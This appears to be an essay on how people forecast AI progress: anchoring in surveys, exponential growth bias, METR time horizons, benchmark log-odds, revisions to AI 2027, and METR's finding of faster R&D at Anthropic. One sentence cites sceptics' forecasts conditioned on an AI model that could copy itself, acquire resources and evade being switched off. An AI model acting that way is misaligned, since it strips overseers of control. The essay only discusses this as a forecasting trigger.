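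Psychologists are also less sure than they used to be about why anchoring happens. If people move away from the anchor in steps, hurrying them should leave them closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four studies with 898 people. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either double or half the true figure. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km longer for rivers with a high hint than for rivers with a low one, although the true lengths were about the same. But people with a two-minute limit were not noticeably more anchored than people with no limit. The hurried group did not report feeling more hurried, which weakens that study, but the other three found no effect of time either. People's estimates do stay too close to the anchor, but this may not be because they start there and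 stop adjusting too soon.

In two of the four studies, people marked a position on a scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number, and anchoring became inconsistent or disappeared. In nearly all AI surveys, respondents type a number.

Knowing about anchoring doesn't seem to protect people from it. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to replicate research in which a warning had appeared to weaken the effect. Neither found that the warning made a difference.

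### One in twenty or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest effect in forecasts about AI that might be anchoring. Alongside its 2022 tournament for superforecasters and experts (XPT), the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. When asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts.

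The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form. The form listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
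|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The institute changed the format and the examples together, so anchoring may not explain the difference in answers. Most people see percentages in settings like elections, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, and "1 in X" in settings like lotteries, so the format alone may suggest what size of number to give. The "1 in X" format also confuses people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is the bigger risk because 700 is the bigger number. These respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new format as a hint that their first answer was too high. Separating the effect of the format from that of the examples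 would take four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, with one of each pair shown the list of examples.

One follow-up does suggest that the example probabilities influenced the answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When his team removed the smallest probabilities from the list but kept the format, several respondents chose the smallest one left. Karger was unsure how to interpret this. The respondents might be badly calibrated, or they might only want to express that the risk is very low and be using whichever listed number seems to fit.

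Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, may have been doing the same with percentages. According to Karger, a *New York Times* journalist asked Khan for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said that she had to be an optimist and that the probability was not zero but maybe 15%.

These results don't show which of the public's answers is closer to the truth. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes two opposite errors. People mostly treat a very small probability as zero, but they give it too much weight when asked to think about it. By the time of Karger's interview, the institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. The effect on them is probably smaller, because they have thought about the subject more than the public has and are more used to probabilities, but even an effect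 much smaller than 750,000-fold could matter.

In a reply to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, one of the researchers behind the panel objected to using this result as evidence about survey questions in general, calling it a problem of measuring low probabilities. That seems right, so the result casts less doubt on forecasts well above zero. A forecaster who gives superintelligence an even chance by 2050 is unlikely to mean one in a million, but one who says "2% by 2030" might just mean "very unlikely" and might have written 1 in 10,000 on another form.

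*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a gap between forecasts from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and anchors may also explain part of it. Changing only the years in the fixed-years version, for example to 5, 10 and 20, would show how much they affect the forecasts.

### An out-of-date revenue figure

The AI Digest's revenue question used an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, and the OpenAI part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and the low starting figure may have held the forecasts down.

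The $16 billion forecast was 3.4 times the old figure of $4.7 billion. If respondents had expected the same growth from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $21.8 billion and missed by $8.6 billion instead of $14.4 billion. The old figure would then account for 40% of the error. Epoch AI did a similar calculation with threefold growth, the top of the range that many respondents mentioned in their explanations, and got $19.2 billion.

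The old baseline explains at most 40% of the miss, and possibly none of it. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times over the 16 months from August 2024 to the end of 2025, or about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying the correct baseline of $6.4 billion by 2.5 also gives $16 billion. A respondent who noticed that the old figure was from August and allowed for it would therefore have given the same forecast from the correct one. The rest of the miss comes from growth that was faster than respondents expected.

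This mistake also differs from the one in the wheel experiment. A person who multiplies a wrong number by a sensible growth rate gets a wrong answer without being biased, and a better number would fix it. Anchoring would mean staying near $4.7 billion even after learning that the figure was out of date.

Another question in the survey shows that a low starting number can have little effect. The form at first gave 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, and the organisers updated it several weeks later, after OpenAI's o3 had reached 71.7%. Some respondents were still reasoning from 55%, but the median forecast turned out too high.

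### Fifteen to twenty-five years away

People who forecast human-level AI may share an unstated starting number of about twenty years. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected. Of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, more than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala reported the same pattern among experts and non-experts, and among recent predictions and old ones that had already failed. If so, the experts' knowledge added nothing to their forecasts, and people were predicting "about twenty years" out of habit.

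Half of that conclusion rested on an error. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and they acknowledged the mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, who gave earlier dates than most other people. The groups were therefore not all repeating one number, though this doesn't show that any of them was right.

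The cluster remains, but it has several possible explanations besides anchoring. Someone who wants attention might choose twenty years because it is close enough to be exciting and far enough away that few people will remember the prediction when it fails. The sample is also selective, as collections of public predictions tend to be. AI Impacts found that dates from surveys were about a decade later than dates volunteered in public.

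A date that keeps receding can even be reasonable. Suppose the chance of the decisive breakthrough is 3.4% every year, regardless of what has happened so far. Until it happens, there is always about a 50% chance that it will come within the next 20 years, because 0.966 to the power of 20 is about 0.5. A forecaster who said "twenty years" in 1960 and again in 2012 would have been correct both times. The chance of no breakthrough in those 52 years would have been about one in six, so its absence would not be very surprising. But this defence only works if research brings the breakthrough no closer, which would be an odd thing for an AI researcher to believe.

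In more recent surveys, the predicted date has not stayed a fixed number of years away. The Expert Survey put high-level machine intelligence 45 years ahead in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. If researchers were anchored to a number in 2016, most of them had moved away from it seven years later. They could still have moved too slowly, but testing that requires asking the same people the same question twice, rather than comparing predictions by different people.

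### Slow updating or a stable opinion

LEAP did this with a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (of the century), agriculture at 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. The panel answered in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the average level that each group expected.

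| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Seventy-four per cent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. But one point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so these participants could still have changed their minds considerably. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

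The other 26% are more puzzling. In nine months when everyone could read the same news, 15% of participants raised their answers by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some of those who lowered their answers may have had good reasons to expect less from AI. It seems more likely that many people's answers vary by that much each time they are asked, and that only the small rise in the average reflects events.

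Whether a rise of 0.20 was too small depends on how much the events of those months should have changed anyone's mind. Laboratory experiments can test whether people change their minds too little, because the correct answer is known. Tversky and Kahneman describe an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are one colour, red or white, and one-third are the other. Someone draws 20 balls and gets 12 red and 8 white. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white one halves them, so the four extra reds make the odds 16 to 1. People asked to judge such odds typically give much less extreme figures, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. But nobody knows how much a new AI model should change the odds that AI will matter as much as agriculture.

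Slow updating can be tested for without knowing the right answer. A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast next year ought to raise it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable. Someone who goes up in one wave should be about as likely to go down as up in the next, allowing for the size of the moves. A long run of small steps in the same direction is a sign of slow updating. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this test in 1987 and found such runs in several kinds of professional forecasts. LEAP has asked its impact question only twice, which gives one revision per person, too few for the test. The superforecasters' larger move doesn't show that they updated better, since they started lower and may have had more to correct.

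Arguments change people's forecasts even less than events do. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the XPT, with prizes for the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. The AI experts did lower their forecast of extinction caused by AI from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. Both sides had privately written down a number before the discussion began, so each had an anchor. But they may also have heard most of the arguments before, in which case they were right to stay near their first numbers.

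A later project by the same institute offers a more direct check. It asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk how particular events would change their estimates. The sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and said they would raise it to 1% if independent evaluators concluded that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off. If that happens and they still say 0.1%, they will have updated too slowly by their own standard, whatever the true risk is.

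## Why stalls and accelerations are hard to predict

Even a panellist who updates promptly has to make an assumption about how fast AI will improve. The usual method is trend extrapolation, which assumes the past rate of change will continue. This goes wrong when the rate changes, and people also make mistakes when extrapolating a constant rate.

### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each period. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that ran 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and asked them to predict its value after another five years. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Most people guessed far too low. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Telling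 participants about exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

A forecaster with this bias can do quite well over one year and very badly over five, because the error compounds. Someone who doubles the index each year, instead of multiplying it by 2.7, gets 296 for the next year, about a quarter below the trend value of about 400. After five years the same person has 4,700 instead of 22,000, which is nearly 80% too low.

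### The METR time horizon

AI researchers work with exponential trends every day, so they might be immune to misjudging them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon that allows a rough check. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a given success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays experienced professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. METR gives the model six attempts at each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

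On 20 April 2026, when the LEAP panel began answering questions about 80% time horizons, the longest of any model was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what the longest would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

Whether those forecasts were sensible depends on which trend you extend. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks and found much faster growth in recent years. The doubling times below are for the 50% time horizon, but METR reports that the 80% trend is very similar.

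| Period behind the trend | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Date it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.7 hours | August 2027 |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours | November 2026 |

(The last two columns start from 1.5 hours on 20 April. With round numbers, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours at the end of the year and a four-month one gives 6.4.)

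The experts' median forecast almost exactly matches the old seven-month trend. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for December and 18 minutes below the experts' median. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast 6 hours.

A single release can deliver months of the progress a trend predicts, so this alone doesn't prove that the experts had chosen the wrong trend. Their answers to a longer-range question are stranger. The institute also asked when the 80% time horizon would reach 8 hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037, but even METR's slowest trend reaches 8 hours in August 2027.

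Exponential growth bias could explain the superforecasters' answer. If the time horizon goes from 1.5 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and then keeps adding the same number of hours each year, it reaches 8 hours in mid-2028. The bias alone would not explain the experts' median of 2030, because a straight line through their forecast reaches 8 hours in about September 2028. The experts must have either answered each question without checking it against the other or expected growth to slow down a lot, which they may have had reasons to expect.

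### Choosing a trend

A forecaster can extrapolate from a long trend, which rests on more data, or a recent one, which is more likely to describe the present. In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the older and newer trends, but growth continued at the faster rate.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, made a similar compromise. In January 2026 the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours, in case growth had sped up, and her 80th percentile at about 40. Seven weeks later, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours and that her forecast looked much too conservative.

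The measurement is also noisy. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in human completion times could move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling times by less than 10%. The doubling times are more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR switched to a new set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

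Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal amounts of progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for a model than tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. Models passed through the easier range between those dates, which may have made progress look faster than it was.

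On 20 November, METR released a larger update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figures, citing the news site The Information. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is probably the 50% time horizon, so it can't settle the LEAP question, which used 80%. But a working week is about 40 hours, which would put the figure near the top of Cotra's range.

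### Stalls and surges on a percentage scale

Most AI tests give a percentage score, which distorts progress in a different way. A percentage cannot keep doubling, because it stops at 100. The score also rises slowly when nearly all the problems are too hard for a model, quickly when many are just within reach, and slowly again when few are left unsolved.

Converting scores to log-odds removes much of this distortion. A score of 40% means the model solves two problems for every three it fails, so the odds are 2/3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, about −0.4. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and the scale has no upper or lower limit.

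Suppose a model scores 2% on a test and its successors gain 0.3 in log-odds every month, without ever speeding up or slowing down.

| Months | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 6% | 18% | 43% | 71% | 89% | 96% |

The underlying rate stays the same throughout, but someone who saw only the first four months might report that AI was barely improving on the test. Between months 8 and 16 the score rises by 53 points, which looks like a breakthrough, and then progress seems to stall.

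FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, roughly followed this path.

| Date | Best score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.9 |
| End of 2025 | 40% | 2 to 3 | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 47 to 3 | 2.8 |

The score rose by 38 points and then by 54, but in log-odds the two rises were 3.5 and 3.2. The second took about nine months instead of thirteen, so progress sped up, though by less than it appears to in percentage points. Todd had expected 32% at the end of 2026. He now thinks he misjudged what steady progress looks like at the bottom of the scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

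However, the scores don't all cover the same problems. Epoch AI expanded FrontierMath from 180 problems to 290 in early 2025, after the 2% score. When scores are this low, a few problems make a large difference. The first step is 4.2 if the true starting score was 1%, but 2.8 if it was 4%. Todd scores the 40% and the 94% against a single forecast, so the later step should be a fairer comparison.

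Converting scores to log-odds doesn't remove every jump. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model in December 2024. If that score is used, more than three-quarters of the first step happened in one month, and progress in 2025 looks slow. Epoch AI later tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%, which makes progress in 2025 look much steadier. Whether progress stalled that year therefore depends partly on which o3 score one accepts.

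### The promises of the 1960s

Some stalls have been real. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote several of the first AI programs, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

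These researchers had real successes to extrapolate from. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, and the organisers thought machine translation might be largely solved in three to five years. But the program used only 250 words and six grammar rules, and adding more created difficulties faster than it improved the translations.

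The mathematician James Lighthill blamed a similar difficulty, the "combinatorial explosion", in a 1973 review of AI for the British government's research funders. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that checks every possibility needs about 35 times as much computing for each extra move it looks ahead. That requires about five doublings of computer speed, which take a decade if speed doubles every two years. Programs can do much better than this by skipping unpromising moves, but the early researchers had still underestimated the exponential growth of the difficulty, which made their forecasts too optimistic.

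Funding cuts then turned a slowdown into a collapse. After a US government committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, the government cut most of its funding for the work. Lighthill's review led Britain to cut AI research at most of its universities. A second "AI winter" followed in the late 1980s, when companies found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, were costly to maintain.

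To predict in 1965 where AI would be in 1985, a researcher had to predict the decisions of funding bodies as well as the progress of research. Disappointing results can prolong a stall by reducing the money available for further work. This could happen again if investors lost confidence, since recent progress has depended on increased spending on computing.

### Claims that scaling had run out

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the newest large models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Companies had relied on scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Many readers concluded that AI progress was about to stall.

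Developers were already improving models another way, by training them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and letting them reason at length before replying. OpenAI had released the first of its reasoning models, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

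Sutskever may have been right about pretraining. The mistake was to assume that a limit on one source of progress was a limit on progress overall. To predict a stall, a forecaster has to know that no other method will take over, which is much harder than noticing that the current one is slowing.

A similar episode followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. In *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) posted METR's finding that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 for the best earlier models. The AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, had included a curve that reached four hours by the end of 2025. One commenter called the result strong evidence against that curve and couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's time horizon that year.

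The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt drew a milder conclusion in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). He wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that the 50% time horizon would reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. He estimated that progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

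The commenter was right about 2025. But by May 2026 Mythos had reached an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than seven times GPT-5's. Some of this increase came from METR changing its tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% time horizon by 55%. If the 80% figure needs the same correction, the horizon grew nearly fivefold in nine months, which is still faster than doubling every four months. During those nine months, people argued that forecasts of rapid progress had failed.

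Reasoning models may have given progress a temporary boost. A company can raise the share of its computing that goes to reinforcement learning from a few per cent to half, but only once. After that, growth has to come from more computing or better methods. Nobody has shown when that point will come, and the November figures contain no sign of it yet.

### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, AI becomes better than any human programmer in March 2027 and then speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence within the year. The authors have revised their forecasts repeatedly since then, which illustrates how hard it is to follow a changing rate of progress.

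They never thought events had an even chance of moving that fast. Daniel Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was then 2028. Later in 2025 he pushed it back, and by the start of 2026 he and Eli Lifland were both giving much later dates. In their next revisions, they moved the dates earlier.

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
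| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build, so the forecasts changed by more than their dates suggest.

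Kokotajlo (2026) explains the April revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. He cut his estimate of the METR doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In a simple calculation, the changes to these two judgements bring the date forward by two years. Under the old assumptions, going from a time horizon of 1.5 hours to three working years (about 6,000 hours) takes 12 doublings of 5.5 months each, or 66 months. Under the new ones, going from 1.5 hours to one working year takes 10.4 doublings of 4 months each, or 42 months. Kokotajlo's actual dates are earlier than this calculation gives because his model allows progress to speed up. The doubling time is based on data, but the time horizon an automated coder needs is largely a guess.

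The group has also compared events with the scenario, and in April 2026 it estimated that they were happening about 65% as fast as in AI 2027. At that rate, counted from the scenario's publication, the superhuman programmer it predicts for March 2027 would arrive about a year late. By August the estimate was 70–90%, which Todd thinks makes AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would be earning in September 2026. It predicted $38 billion a year, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

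A scenario built from the most likely duration of each step will usually be too fast, because a step that should take three months can finish at most three months early but can run a year late. The authors knew this, and should have expected progress at somewhat below 100% of the scenario's pace.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians have moved by a year or two at a time, small shifts compared with their ranges for superintelligence, which are each more than a century wide. Most of this movement is within the uncertainty the group had already stated, but readers who treat each new median as a firm prediction will see it as a change of mind.

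### Faster progress at Anthropic

The November revision had a more specific cause. On 5 November METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

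Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement with an index that combines many benchmark scores. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

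METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues got the same figure, which they put five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

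They had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks that people who were surprised had ignored what the companies were already telling them.

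When a measured result is very unlikely under a model, the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose the 4% estimate was sound, and METR's method was four times as likely to show a speed-up this large if it was real as if it wasn't. The chance that it was real would still be only about 14%. Lifland and colleagues decided that their model was mainly at fault. They had other evidence for this, such as Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI already does. But some of that evidence is staff estimates of their own productivity, and developers have misjudged their own speed before.

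Outsiders can't easily check the measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The data points that most favour a continuing acceleration come from models Anthropic has not released. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew the published graph and found that it also fits one large jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Earlier that year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* warned that Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat.

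Long-range forecasts depend heavily on the size of the speed-up. If superintelligence is 20 years away at the old pace, it is about 15 years away at 1.3 times that pace, 10 at twice the pace, and less than 7 at three times the pace. The range of speed-ups METR would find unsurprising therefore gives forecasts that differ by nearly nine years, even if progress never speeds up again.

### The case for a feedback loop

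Progress could well speed up again, because better AI can do more AI research, which produces better AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose the METR time horizon starts at two hours and its first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings would bring it to about a working year.

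| Each doubling takes | First two doublings | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the one before | 7.2 months | 18 months |
| The same time | 8 months | 40 months |
| 20% more time than the one before | 8.8 months | 104 months |

The fastest and slowest paths are less than two months apart after two doublings, which is far less than METR's measurement error, but seven years apart after ten. A forecaster who waits for the data to show which path AI is on may not find out until the fast path is nearly finished.

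Lifland and colleagues think AI is on something like the fast path. They extrapolated several measures of how well AI can do research, and most of the results put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or by mid-2028. These methods all assume that a trend visible for a year or less will continue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

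### The case for bottlenecks

Speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that ten times faster, they finish their projects about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI writes the code instantly, they finish only twice as fast, because they still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run, and work out what the results mean.

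METR's November update suggests that models are still weak at deciding what to try. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but there is no automatic way to check whether a research direction is good.

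The gap also appears in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks taken from its work. The writer Ramez Naam compared estimates of METR time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on tasks inside the companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

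A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If time horizons on real work grew as fast as those on METR's tasks, they would be roughly 20 months behind, so the gap alone does not refute the METR trend. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company is little evidence of a trend, but the evidence for acceleration is limited in the same way.

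The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. He welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Models are getting better at open-ended work too. METR rated recent ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI only has to match people at the parts of AI research that are now bottlenecks. Lifland's group and the sceptics disagree mainly about whether it can do so soon. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks this hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

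## How closeness to the work and personal stakes affect forecasts

People inside AI companies know things about the next models that nobody else does, which seems a good reason to prefer their forecasts. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful for judging the company's progress, but Anthropic's own researchers can still see it. However, insiders are also predicting the success of their own work, often with money or a reputation at stake.

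### What insiders can see

A company usually has a model for some time before releasing it, so its staff can test abilities that outsiders only read about later. They also know what their colleagues are trying, how much computing power the company has ordered, and what has failed. An outsider who reads about one success can't tell how many attempts it took.

This inside knowledge helps more with short-term forecasts than with long-term ones. If staff see a model six months before the public does, and METR time horizons double every four months, the staff know of a time horizon 2.8 times as long as the best public one. That is a large advantage in predicting next year's test scores. But six months is only 2% of Etzioni's 25 years, and knowing about today's experiments is little help in guessing what researchers will try in 2040. Insiders can be surprised even in the short term, as OpenAI's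 researchers were by the Navier–Stokes solution.

Most AI researchers are not insiders in this sense. A professor who works on computer vision may know no more about unreleased language models than an economist. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. The computer scientists' technical knowledge doesn't seem to have made their forecasts very different from the others', though this doesn't show which group is most accurate.

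### The planning fallacy

Being close to a project can also make forecasts worse. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky named the "planning fallacy", people's tendency to believe that their own project will go as planned even when they know that most similar projects have run late. People take the inside view when they estimate a date by working through the steps of a plan, and the outside view when they ask how long similar projects took.

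Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in their final semester when they would hand in their theses, and for best-case and worst-case dates.

| Forecast | Average prediction | Average actual time | Finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 55.5 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% |
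| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 48.7% |

More than half the students missed even their worst-case date. The average actual time leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so it understates the delay. Still, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77). An insider can therefore know which of two projects will finish first and still expect both too soon.

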